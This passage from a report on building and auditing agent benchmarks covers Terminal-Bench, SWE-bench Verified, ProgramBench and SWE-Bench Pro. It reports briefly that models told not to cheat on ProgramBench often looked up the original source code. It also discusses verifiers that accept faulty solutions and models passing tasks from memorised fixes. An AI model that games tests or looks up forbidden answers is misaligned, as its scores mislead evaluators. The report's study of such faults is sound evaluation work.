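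The writer usually found and combined facts first, then wrote a question asking for the result. Two other people answered each question independently to check that the answers matched. Of 623 newly written questions, 68% were valid as written, ranging from 75% at the easiest level to 47% at the hardest. The writers repaired or dropped the rest. More steps give two careful people more chances to reach different answers, so requiring a single answer probably causes long tasks to be dropped or rewritten more often than short ones.

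Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions sound unnatural because of the details added to guarantee a single answer. A real user would ask something vaguer, and a good assistant would cite its sources or rely on the most trustworthy one. The researchers left out such questions because the answers are hard to grade. They also limited web tasks to reading, so no question requires an agent to post a comment or book a meeting.

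BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 hard search questions, takes the same idea further. *LakeQA* (2026) describes how a writer started with a known fact and added conditions until only that fact fitted. The writer then checked that a few simple searches did not reveal it. If another person found the answer within ten minutes, the writer added more conditions. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a similar Korean benchmark, also requires answers that are hard to find but easy to verify. It bars questions that rely on private, paid or downloaded sources, which rules out much of what a lawyer or market analyst consults.

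A writer who starts from a known fact and works backwards to a question knows that an answer exists, but not that it is the only one. The writer can check that the fact meets every condition in the question, but would have to search the entire web to prove that nothing else does. People doing research outside a benchmark don't know in advance whether their question has one answer, several or none. Someone looking for a trial of a new drug in children may correctly conclude that nobody has run one, and a writer who starts from a known fact will never produce a question like that.

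### Tasks supplied by volunteers and professionals

Terminal-Bench tests agents that type commands into a text terminal. Its makers invited outside contributors to submit tasks and accepted some. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), version 2.0 has 89 hand-crafted tasks, ranging from compiling code to training models. Each task includes an instruction, a container, tests and a reference solution. A contributor therefore needed a problem that they could solve, fit into a container and test automatically.

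Volunteers are also likely to submit problems they find interesting. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *TerminalWorld* that experts tend to write adversarial puzzles to make a benchmark hard, and that these differ from routine terminal work. They instead collected 80,870 recordings of terminal sessions that developers had posted on a public website. They used a language model to infer the developer's goal, write a request for it and clean up the recorded commands to serve as the reference solution.

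Of the 80,870 recordings, 9,492 survived the first filters, which removed private data, destructive commands, full-screen text editors, Windows systems, proprietary software and aimless sessions. An agent recreated a working environment for 5,035 of these, and 1,530 ended up with satisfactory tests, about 1.9% of the original recordings. Chu and colleagues observe that most of the recordings were planned demonstrations, which made the reference solutions easier to extract. The developer usually knew the solution beforehand, so the collection will contain few recordings of people struggling with a fault and giving up.

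The two sources still produce quite different tasks. Of the 1,280 commands in TerminalWorld, 91% are absent from Terminal-Bench. Agents' scores on Terminal-Bench correlated at only 0.20 with their scores on 200 reviewed TerminalWorld tasks. The comparison covers a small number of strong systems, so chance could explain part of the low correlation. Even so, the ranking of agents on one source of tasks may not hold on another.

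Experienced professionals write the tasks for OpenAI's GDPval (2025), basing them on their real work, such as a legal brief or an engineering drawing. For each task, the professional supplies the request, any reference files and a finished example. Other people in the same occupation then compare the AI's version with the human one without knowing which is which. Because people do the grading, GDPval can include documents that no test could score, but each task still starts from self-contained work that a professional could finish and hand over.

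Collecting tasks from professionals is difficult. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 desktop tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, tried several ways of finding tasks. Interviews with practitioners produced good candidates but cost too much to use widely. Questionnaires were quick to send out but produced few usable tasks, because respondents misjudged how complex a task should be and rarely answered follow-up questions about missing context. About 90% of the final tasks came from a small group of trained annotators, who had learned each field from tutorials, documentation and experiments with the software. They also drew on online discussions and their own work.

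The missing context matters because it is often part of the job. An accountant may know which of two conflicting records to trust without being able to explain why on a form. *OSWorld 2.0* recreates some of this context with conflicting documents and a simulated user who can answer questions, but the annotators have to know what the conflict is and how to resolve it before they can build the task. *OSWorld 2.0* also notes that companies rarely publish their complex workflows, which often involve sensitive data or in-house tools, so public material leans toward beginners' tutorials and isolated problems.

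A paid job is evidence that somebody valued the work. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer (2025) uses more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, worth $1 million in total. In some, the agent writes code, and tests written by professional engineers check it by operating the finished application as a user would. In others, the agent chooses among freelancers' proposals, and the verifier compares its choice with the original manager's. In both cases the client chose the work before anyone had solved it, which is unusual among these sources. However, OpenAI chose from jobs that had already ended in a solution or a decision. The jobs also all came from one company, Expensify, and were work it was willing to give to outsiders.

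### Breaking working code

Software can also generate tasks in bulk. SWE-smith, an early system for this, starts with a Python project whose tests pass and has a language model introduce a bug. In one method, the model edits a chosen function to break it. In another, it rewrites the function from a description without seeing the original code, and any mistakes it makes become the bug. The original code is the reference solution, so nobody has to write one.

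Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-at-Scale*, wanted the bugs to look more like those developers make. They collected 13,407 real bug fixes from 688 repositories and reversed each one, training a small language model to take the corrected file and produce the change back to the faulty version. Given a correct file, the model proposes a change that should break it.

The system applies this change and runs the project's tests. If at least one test that used to pass now fails, the bug qualifies. Otherwise the model tries again, up to five times in the main experiments, before the system abandons that file. For a bug that qualifies, a second language model receives the change and a failing test's code and output, then writes an issue describing the problem as a user might report it. A variant called SWE-at-Scale+ first describes the bug in words and has another model write the code, without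 telling it that the change is meant to cause a fault.

Three software engineers compared the generated bugs with real ones from SWE-bench Verified and chose the one they would be more likely to meet at work. By majority vote, they chose the generated bug in 55.9% of cases for SWE-at-Scale and 61.2% for the variant, compared with 51.8% for the best version of SWE-smith's rewriting method. The generated tasks were also harder. Four models solved between 70% and 97% of SWE-bench Verified but only 32% to 48% of the SWE-at-Scale tasks. The generated bugs involved somewhat larger changes, averaging about 19 lines against 14 for the real ones. Some of the difference in difficulty may also come from the issues. The model that writes them receives the code of only one failing test, even if the bug breaks several things, so an agent can fail because the issue doesn't mention part of the damage.

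The test rule makes injected bugs differ from real ones in a more basic way. An injected bug qualifies only if the existing tests catch it, whereas a bug that a user reports in a well-tested project has usually escaped those tests, and the developer adds a new test along with the fix. The method therefore favors bugs that a routine test run would have stopped before release and discards those most likely to reach users. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may lose realistic bugs that the tests do not cover, especially in projects with weak tests. The engineers judged only bugs that had qualified, so their preferences are not evidence of how much this matters.

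Generated bugs also reflect how the model's training examples were selected. The 13,407 examples came from collections of fixed issues, including an earlier version of SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live, so the model learned only from bugs that someone had fixed. It can combine these bugs in new ways in new files, but it has no examples of the bugs that developers gave up on.

### A working program as the answer key

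*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) makes tasks from finished programs, without needing a bug. An agent receives a program that it can run but not read, along with the user documentation, and must write new source code that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg and the database SQLite. The median program has 8,635 lines of code.

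To make the verifier, another agent explores the original program and its source code, tries many inputs and records the results as tests. It measures which lines of code the tests run and writes more tests for the lines they miss. The pipeline keeps a test only if the original program passes it every time and a dummy program fails it. The median task has 770 tests. The agent being evaluated never sees the tests, but it can run the original program to see what output any input should produce. It can use any programming language and organize the code as it likes.

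This method avoids several of the filters on scraped issues, because a project that compiles into a standalone program can be used even if it has no tickets, linked fixes or tests of its own. In May 2026, no model passed all the tests for any program. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. Yang and colleagues note that the tests cover only behavior, so a rebuilt program could pass while running far more slowly than the original.

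ProgramBench tests how well an agent can design code when the program's behavior is already settled. The agent has to reproduce what an existing program does, even where the original is wrong. The benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can work out what a program should do, which people in most new software projects have to settle as they go, often with users who disagree or change their minds.

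### What changes when an author replaces the ticket

Authored tasks avoid some faults common in scraped ones. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu et al., 2026) gives two examples from real repositories. In one, an issue required a program to check a full identifier, but the tests accepted a match on its first seven characters. In the other, the issue named the file and the text to change, which left the agent little to work out. An author who writes the request and the verifier together can make them agree and leave out such hints.

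People who write tasks can also keep new answers off the web, as GAIA's rules require. Tasks generated from public code lack this protection. When Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access on ProgramBench and told them not to cheat, a panel of language-model judges flagged 20% to 36% of the attempts by the three stronger models for cheating, mostly for looking up the original source code. The standard version of the benchmark therefore has no internet access.

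Clear requests can still be hard to write. *WebChoreArena* (2025), which follows WebArena's template method, found that vague instructions in WebArena often led to reasonable answers being marked wrong, though it acknowledges that agents need to handle ambiguity in real use. When a task has too many acceptable results to check, *OSWorld 2.0* requires that the instruction be made more specific or the task removed. This makes grading fairer but leaves the benchmark with fewer requests that allow room for judgment.

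An author who can't think of a way to solve or grade a task usually doesn't write it down. Researchers can count abandoned tickets but not these unwritten tasks, so rejection counts for authored benchmarks cover only tasks that someone chose to write.

| Source | Inclusion rule | Likely omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Merged fixes (SWE-bench) | A developer fixed a ticket and changed the tests | Declined requests, abandoned attempts, fixes without tests |
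| Requests for copied sites and desktops (WebArena, OSWorld) | The authors can carry out the request and write a check | Commercial software, specialist work, results that a script cannot read |
| Questions written from answers (GAIA, BrowseComp) | The writer has a short answer that appears to be unique | Questions with several good answers or none |
| Open call (Terminal-Bench) | A contributor supplies a problem, tests and a solution | Routine work, problems that contributors could not solve |
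| Recorded sessions (TerminalWorld) | A developer posted a session that an agent can replay | Failed sessions, proprietary or full-screen software |
| Work samples (GDPval) | A professional supplies a request and a finished product | Confidential work, work that depends on colleagues or unwritten context |
| Freelance jobs (SWE-Lancer) | A client's job ended in a solution or a decision | Cancelled jobs, work that companies keep in-house |
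| Injected bugs (SWE-at-Scale, SWE-smith) | A change makes a passing test fail | Bugs that existing tests miss, reports that need no code change |
| Working programs (ProgramBench) | The program compiles, runs alone and gives repeatable results | Deciding what to build, speed, changes to existing code |

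## Running a reference solution to show that a task can be solved

Task makers usually already have a solution, whether the task comes from a merged fix or an author's own idea, and they test it before adding the task to the benchmark. They start a fresh copy of the environment, apply the reference solution and confirm that the verifier reports a pass. Then they start another fresh copy, change nothing and confirm that the verifier reports a failure. For the login flaw described earlier, the verifier must pass the repaired program and fail the original one.

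Software benchmarks often apply these controls to each test, as SWE-bench does with its fail-to-pass tests. Both the original code and the reference solution must also pass the pass-to-pass tests, which check that existing features still work.

A passing reference run proves that the task can be solved in this environment in at least one way that the verifier accepts. The verifier may still accept wrong solutions, because a failing empty run proves only that it rejects an attempt that does nothing. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark, describes a task to add a cache, a store of recent results. The tests rejected the original code, but they covered only what happens when the cache fails, so they would have accepted a cache that never stores or returns anything.

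The empty-submission rule also excludes some legitimate tasks. The τ-bench task involving a forbidden ticket change, for example, can satisfy the rule only if the verifier checks more than the booking, such as what the agent told the customer.

### The case for requiring a solution

Suppose an agent completes 10 of 100 tasks that nobody had solved before. If all 100 are possible, its success rate on possible tasks is 10%. If only 20 are possible, the rate is 50%. The score is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the 90 failures how much ability the agent lacks. A working reference solution for every task would show that all 100 are possible. Only the failed tasks need one, because a pass from a sound verifier already proves that a task is possible.

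Zhu and colleagues included this requirement in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which draws on 17 widely used agent benchmarks and earlier reports of faults in them. A task fails their criterion of task validity if it is impossible, so that even a capable agent fails, or if it has a shortcut that lets an incapable agent pass.

Under the checks for task validity, benchmark makers should state which software versions a task needs and make sure outside services stay available. They should clear leftover data between runs, keep the answers away from the agent and freeze the setup so it can't change after release. They should also confirm that the recorded answers are correct and that each task can be solved. The online version, UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, calls for a solver that "can automatically solve all challenges".

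The checks for outcome validity, which requires that a pass from the verifier mean real success, depend on what the verifier grades:

- For written answers, the verifier should accept equivalent wording but not reward an agent for listing every possible answer.
- For code, the makers should check the tests by hand, measure how much of the code they exercise and remove any whose results vary from run to run.
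- For changes to an environment, the verifier should accept every state that a successful attempt could produce and notice unwanted changes elsewhere.

A reference run helps mainly with task validity. It reaches one successful state, so it can't show that the verifier would accept the others.

When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, they found seven with flaws in task validity and seven with flaws in outcome validity. In OSWorld's section on the Chrome browser, 13 of 46 tasks had broken because live websites had changed since the benchmark's release. These faults lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points. Rerunning known solutions would probably have exposed the faults, because the verifier checked for page elements that no longer existed.

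### Missing information and rejected alternatives

The person who wrote the reference solution may have known something that the instructions leave out. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the instructions told agents to fall back on the name of an application's folder. Two agents did so and reported "Sample.app", but they failed because the test expected "Sample", as the reference solution removes the ".app" ending. Running the reference solution doesn't reveal this problem, because it passes the test every time.

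Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks without changing any reference solution. In 141 of them, the main fault was that the tests required behavior, names or files that were not in the instructions. Many of the others had faults in the grading setup. For example, some verifiers required every test in a file to pass, so an unrelated failure could cause a correct solution to be rejected.

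The revised instructions had to pass a stronger check than a reference run. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a solution from the revised text alone. The revision went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. A pass shows that the text gives at least one competent person enough information to solve the task. This check takes much more work than a reference run. The 23 engineers who reviewed and repaired the tasks spent 404 hours on them. Applying the check to every task would also exclude any that one engineer could not finish in the time available.

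Even when the request is clear, the verifier may reject a correct solution that differs from the reference. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django. A user asked that a date-entry form stop crashing when it receives a very large year, month or day. The test requires the form's code to return exactly "0-0-0", which the request never mentions. A developer could reasonably fix the crash by returning the submitted values instead, as the form already does for other invalid dates, but this solution would fail the test.

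Aggarwal and Hu had two language models compare each task's request with its tests, and flagged the task if both models labeled the tests as likely to reject some reasonable fix. They flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of its flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

That gap alone doesn't prove that the tests are unfair, because flagged tasks might be harder. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had a model loosen the flagged tests and reran 2,186 failed solutions that had broken no existing features, and 61% passed. Some of those that passed were probably still wrong, since loosening a fair test also lets bad solutions through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed solutions passed, and most of those they inspected had missed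 a related case. They treat the gain in scores from loosening the flagged tests, up to 12 percentage points, as an upper limit.

As usual, the reference solution had to pass the loosened tests, and the original code had to fail at least one of them. The strict and loose versions both met these conditions, so these checks could not show which version graded solutions correctly.

### Time limits and changes after release

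A reference run also shows only that a task could be solved on the day of the run. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose makers had reviewed its tasks extensively before release. Within months, 28 of the 89 tasks needed repair. Twelve had broken because something outside the task had changed, such as a software package or a website. Language models reviewing the tasks often gave conflicting answers about which ones had this problem, so the researchers relied on rerunning the reference solutions to find them.

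The most common fault was a mismatch between the instructions and the verifier, which affected 16 tasks. One verifier required a database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, but the instructions didn't say so. A reference solution that leaves the file alone would pass, so rerunning it wouldn't reveal the missing instruction.

Eight tasks had problems with their environment or with limits on time, memory or computing power. These counts add up to more than 28 because some tasks had more than one kind of fault. A reference solution can run quickly because somebody has already worked out what to do, while an agent also needs time to explore the files and recover from mistakes. Buchanan and colleagues raised limits that were too tight, usually to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and verifier used. This leaves a margin but doesn't show how long an agent would need to find the solution.

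Time limits had a large effect on scores. More than half of the failed attempts on the repaired benchmark ran out of time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower with one set of agent software than with another, and most of that gap disappeared when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as much time. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours for every task, and its makers report that leading models rarely or never run out of time.

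### The Terminal-Bench 3 audit

If every agent fails a task, the task may be too hard for current models or it may be faulty. A September 2026 audit tried to tell these cases apart using the production record of Terminal-Bench 3. The record covers 1,081 pull requests, most of which proposed tasks. Agents attempted 639 tasks a total of 28,801 times, an average of 45 attempts per task, at a logged cost of $105,933. Terminal-Bench 3.0 launched with only 74 tasks.

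The audit examined the 125 tasks, out of 639, that no agent had legitimately solved. It used the recorded reference runs, empty submissions, agent attempts, deliberate attempts to cheat and reviewers' comments. It applied its checks in order and gave each task one label.

| Finding | Tasks | Share of the 125 |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution was broken | 14 | 11% |
| Infrastructure failures dominated the attempts | 8 | 6% |
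| Only a fault in the verifier allowed a pass | 4 | 3% |
| The record did not establish that the task could be solved | 21 | 17% |
| Certified unsolved | 78 | 62% |

The audit checked the reference solution first because, if it fails, there is no proof that the task is possible, and the agents' failures are hard to interpret. If it worked, the audit next checked whether agents had a fair chance to attempt the task or whether crashes and unavailable services stopped them. It then looked for tasks that agents could pass only by getting around the verifier. Because each task has one label, a task with a broken reference solution and unreliable infrastructure would count only under the first fault. The counts for later faults may therefore be too low.

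For 47 of the 125 tasks (38%), the record did not show that a score of zero meant a lack of ability. Using all 125 in a benchmark as evidence of what AI cannot do would go beyond what the record supports.

Dropping the 47 tasks makes the remaining failures easier to interpret, but it could introduce the opposite error by removing some of the hardest tasks. Some of the 21 uncertified tasks may be possible but so hard that nobody had a convincing solution. Where the reference solution is broken, a different one might work. If all 35 tasks in these two groups were sound and their verifiers reliable, the record would contain 113 genuinely unsolved tasks instead of 78.

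The evidence for the 78 certified tasks is also uneven. Only 25 had two or more recorded reference runs, and the other 53 had one. The audit used a frozen record, so it depended on the runs that contributors and reviewers had made during production. A single run is weak evidence if a task behaves unpredictably. If a faulty environment lets the correct solution pass 80% of the time, one run would miss the fault 80% of the time, three runs about 51% (0.8³), and ten runs about 11% (0.8¹⁰). In SWE-rebench V2, about 3% of the tasks that had passed every earlier check gave inconsistent results over three runs.

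Running the same solution repeatedly can expose an unreliable environment, but it can't reveal that the verifier rejects other correct solutions. To catch that problem, the audit recommends using solutions that people write independently. It also doesn't treat certification as proof that a task is hard. Agents may have failed because the instructions left out a detail or because setup went wrong, before they reached the difficult part.

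### How SWE-Serve admitted its tasks

*SWE-Serve*, a benchmark from September 2026, used more checks before admitting a task. Its tasks come from changes to SGLang, open-source software that runs language models and answers users' requests. Williams, Farris and colleagues (2026) began with 786 records from release notes, development plans and maintainers' suggestions. They kept 203 as possible sources, turned these into 156 candidate tasks and admitted 53. Some of the 156 are revised versions of the same task, so the 34% admission rate counts some tasks more than once.

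Every admitted task had to meet strict versions of the usual controls. The unchanged code had to fail every fail-to-pass test and pass every pass-to-pass test, and the reference solution had to pass both sets. For tasks that measure speed, the researchers repeated these runs on different machines because timings vary.

They also checked agents' attempts for correct solutions that the verifier rejected, incomplete solutions that it accepted, and failures caused by the environment. Human reviewers then decided whether to admit, revise or exclude each candidate task. In one review of 54 candidates, 27 needed changes to the verifier, and 22 of those involved changes to the scoring tests themselves.

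Nine of the admitted tasks had no successful attempts when the researchers checked. Reviewers examined the instructions, tests and agents' work before accepting the failures as evidence of difficulty. Agents later solved four of the nine, which confirmed that those four could be solved. The other five remained unsolved in all the published runs.

Many of the rejected candidates could be solved, because SGLang's maintainers had already accepted a working change. Fourteen needed hardware outside the benchmark's standard setup, such as several graphics processors or machines. For another 14, the accepted change, or the behavior it was meant to produce, did not run properly in the benchmark's environment. Together they make up more than a quarter of the 103 rejections. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark therefore omits work that coordinates several processors or machines.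 Other candidates were rejected because of their scope, overlap with other tasks or how often agents solved them.

SWE-Serve's results also show how much the choice of tests can matter even when a reference solution passes. For 19 tasks, the verifier starts a complete model server and sends it requests as a user would. When Williams and colleagues removed these tests from the scoring, the agents' pass rate on the same submissions rose from 45.9% to 69.4%. The reference solutions pass with or without the server tests, so running those solutions could not have revealed that a verifier without the tests would accept so many faulty submissions.

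## Human review of whether a task is fair and solvable

A reference solution passes its own tests even when the request leaves out something the tests require, so benchmark makers also ask people to read the tasks. The best-known review of this kind produced SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that AI companies used as their standard measure of coding ability for about eighteen months.

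### How reviewers screened SWE-bench

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) starts from a suspicion that some SWE-bench tasks were nearly impossible and that the benchmark therefore understated what agents could do. In one task, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user had noticed that a function ignored its "copy" option and asked whether they were missing something. The developers decided to retire the option in a discussion that agents never see, so the test requires a warning, in exact words, that the option is unused and will be removed in a later version. An agent that made the option work would have resolved the complaint but failed the test.

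OpenAI recruited 93 developers with Python experience, who had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that its own engineers had labelled. Three reviewers assessed each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. They scored the clarity of the request and the fairness of the fail-to-pass tests from 0 to 3, where 2 or 3 meant a severe fault. They could also report any other major problem, and they estimated how long a developer would need for the task, assuming it was sound. OpenAI used the worst of the three scores on each question, so a single severe score was enough to remove a task.

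At least one reviewer found the request severely underspecified in 38.3% of the tasks, and at least one thought the tests might reject valid solutions in 61.1%. The review removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and other faults, leaving about 539. OpenAI then kept as many tasks of more than an hour as it could and chose the rest at random from the shorter ones. It dropped only about 39 tasks at this stage, so the preference for long tasks made little difference.

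The review itself had a much larger effect in the other direction. Reviewers judged that 22.2% of the 1,699 tasks (about 377) would take more than an hour, but only 45 of the final 500 are that long. If OpenAI included every long task that passed, about 12% of the long tasks passed the review, compared with about 37% of the shorter ones.

Reviewers could reject long tasks more often without being prejudiced against them, because a larger change involves more decisions and a short ticket is less likely to specify them all. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), which reanalyzes the published labels, has figures that fit this explanation. The reference solution changes 78.2 lines on average in tasks where all three reviewers thought the tests unfair, compared with 14.2 where all three accepted them. Removing tasks with unfair tests therefore also removes most of the big changes, which makes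 the score less useful to a company whose tickets often lead to big changes.

### What it costs to remove a task on one flag

Suppose a task is dropped if any of three reviewers flags it, and each reviewer wrongly flags a sound task 10% of the time, independently of the others. A sound task passes all three with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%, so the review discards 27.1% of sound tasks. If each reviewer has a separate 10% chance of wrongly flagging the request and the tests, there are six chances for an error, and the review discards 46.9% of sound tasks.

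In return, very few flawed tasks pass review. Suppose half of 1,000 candidate tasks are flawed, and each reviewer notices a flawed task 70% of the time.

| Rule | Sound tasks kept, of 500 | Flawed tasks kept, of 500 | Flawed share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any flag | 365 | 14 | 3.6% |
| Remove on two or more flags | 486 | 108 | 18.2% |

OpenAI acknowledged that its rule would probably remove too many tasks, but preferred to be confident about those that remained. This is sensible for a benchmark in which failure is supposed to indicate a lack of ability. However, the sound tasks it removes are unlikely to be a random selection, because reviewers are more likely to hesitate over requests that require some interpretation.

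In the published labels, at least one of the three reviewers called the request underspecified in about 650 tasks. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* reports that all three did so in 61 of those, or 9%. At least one reviewer called the tests unfair in about 1,039 tasks, and all three did in 321 of those, or 31%. Most removals therefore rested on the opinion of one or two of the three reviewers.

Disagreement does not prove that the removed tasks were sound, since two reviewers can miss a fault that the third sees. All three can also miss a fault. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* checked the roughly 660 tasks whose tests nobody had flagged and discarded 148 from its dataset, mainly because the tests required an exact error message that the request never gave. The calculation above assumes that reviewers err independently, but adding reviewers does little to catch a fault that they all tend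 to overlook.

The same trade-off applies when language models do the reviewing. Aggarwal and Hu tried their two model judges on 206 tasks for which people's earlier judgments or agents' results had already indicated whether the tests were too strict. When both judges had to flag a task, they caught 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. If a flag from either judge had been enough, as in OpenAI's review, the rates would have been 94% and 18%. The 206 tasks were clear cases, and both rules would presumably do worse on borderline ones.

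Later benchmarks that followed the same guidelines removed a much smaller share of tasks. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which covers several programming languages, dropped 34% of 2,456 candidates after two reviewers labelled each task and agreed on a final label. *MobileDev-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks from mobile apps, dropped 24.8% of 541. The review procedure may explain the gap, but so may differences between the projects the tasks came from. Still, the 68.3% is not a reliable measure of how much of SWE-bench was broken.

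### Why scores rose after the review

GPT-4o solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, using the same agent software. OpenAI found that scores also rose within bands of estimated difficulty, most clearly in the two easiest, which hold most of the tasks. Verified has a larger share of short tasks, but that alone would raise only the overall score, not the scores within each band. OpenAI took the rise within bands as a sign that the review had removed impossible tasks at every level of difficulty.

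The shift toward short tasks is too small to explain much. If GPT-4o had solved none of the tasks that take more than an hour, its overall score of 16% would correspond to 20.6% on the shorter ones. Shorter tasks make up 91% of Verified, so the new mix would have raised the overall score to 18.7% at most. That leaves more than 14 points unexplained, though this calculation ignores any shift among the tasks under an hour.

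The rise in scores within time bands is weaker evidence that the removed tasks were impossible. The review also removed tasks that were possible but vaguely worded, and removing those would also raise scores within a band. Reviewers had estimated the time for each task assuming it was sound, so a vaguely worded ten-minute fix fell into the same band as a clearly worded one.

The two scores can be used to estimate roughly what share of the removed tasks GPT-4o solved. Of the tasks examined, 31.7% passed the review. At a success rate of 33.2%, they would supply 10.5 of the 16 percentage points that GPT-4o scored on the original benchmark. The other 5.5 points must have come from the removed tasks, so GPT-4o solved about 8% of them. If all the removed tasks had been impossible, its score on Verified would have been about 50%.

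The 8% success rate on the removed tasks is about a quarter of the rate on the tasks that were kept. Many of the removed tasks were probably close to impossible, as OpenAI suspected, but a model from 2024 could pass a sizeable minority of them. Some of those passes may have come from lucky guesses or memory, so they don't show that the removed tasks were fair.

### What the reviewers missed

By early 2026 the best published score on SWE-bench Verified had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it was unclear whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to faults in the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

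Reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were overly strict because they enforced details of one particular solution. In 26, the tests checked behavior that the request did not mention. The other seven had assorted problems.

One of the tasks with overly strict tests involves Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user asked for its diagrams to show the types that programmers write next to their variables. The developer who added this feature wrote a function called "get_annotation", which the tests import by name. An agent can produce correct diagrams without a function of that name, but the tests then crash before checking anything. SWE-bench's rule against naming errors was meant to exclude tasks like this but failed to exclude this one, and three human reviewers also let it through.

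One task with the second fault comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. A user reported that a function for solving equations in modular arithmetic missed a root in one special case. The pull request that fixed this also resolved two other tickets about the same function, and its tests cover all three. The agent receives only one of the tickets. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the bug described in that ticket but failed the tests for the other two.

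The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. The true share of flawed tasks could be higher, because the engineers did not examine the other 362 tasks, which o3 solved reliably.

It is also well above an earlier estimate from the research group Epoch AI. Brand and Denain (2025) estimated in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that 5% to 10% of the tasks are flawed. They took the 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions had solved, checked 40 by hand and judged 14 invalid. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. The 10% figure allows for similar faults among tasks that only one or two of the five had solved.

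Part of the difference comes from the number of tasks considered. If Brand and Denain's 35% rate held for all 138 of OpenAI's tasks, about 48 would be invalid, or 9.7% of the benchmark. OpenAI counted 82 because it found faults in a larger share of the tasks it examined, 59%. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap between the two rates, since a sample of 40 has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Brand and Denain were not especially lenient either. They counted one task as invalid because its ticket mentioned a failure with negative hours and the tests also tried negative minutes, which many programmers would think a fair extension. OpenAI had more people review each task, and six reviewers will usually find faults that two would miss.

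Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, examined all 500 tasks, including those that every agent solves. They asked the narrower question of whether each pull request matches its paired ticket, and found a mismatch in 68 tasks (13.6%). The most common problem, in 30 tasks, was a defective pull request that introduced a new bug or needed a later change to complete the fix. One SymPy fix, for instance, solved the reported problem but made other tests fail at random.

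Wang and colleagues counted a request as incomplete only if a maintainer had asked for more information or agreed to change what was wanted. This rule makes the judgment less subjective, but it may miss incomplete requests when a maintainer knows the project well enough not to ask. They found only one task whose tests required exact wording that the ticket didn't give, while Aggarwal and Hu flagged 117 of the same 500 tasks for overly strict tests of any kind. Published estimates of the share of faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified range from about 5% to 23%, and much of that range comes from disagreement about what counts as a fault.

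### How agents pass flawed tasks

If the 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had found seriously flawed were impossible, no agent could score above 83.6% on SWE-bench Verified. Vals AI, a company that tests models, reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.00% by September 2026, which leaves 15 tasks unsolved. Even if all 15 were among the 82, Claude Opus 5 passed the other 67.

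Some of these passes may be good guesses. Aggarwal and Hu looked at four tasks that their judges had flagged but human reviewers considered fine. In each one, the tests did require a specific choice that the request left open, such as the order of items in a list. Nearly all the leading agents passed anyway, probably because they tend to make the same choices as the developers. An agent can also pick up a project's conventions from the surrounding code.

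Other solutions come from memory of the original fixes, which are public. OpenAI noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its engineers considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, a Django task, require a new parameter called "edit_only", which the request does not specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1.

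OpenAI then looked for leakage systematically. It gave GPT-5 the full details of every task and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns to elicit what they had memorized. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the request for certain tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the request and the fix when given only a task's identification number.

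This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how many of their passes depended on having seen them. Leakage matters most on flawed tasks, because an agent that remembers the original fix already has the detail that the request leaves out. OpenAI concluded that further gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure during training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

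### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro rewrote unclear requests, whereas SWE-bench Verified discarded them. Rewriting keeps more of the difficult work in the benchmark, but it depends on the writer noticing everything the tests require. In July 2026, five months after recommending SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks and withdrew its recommendation.

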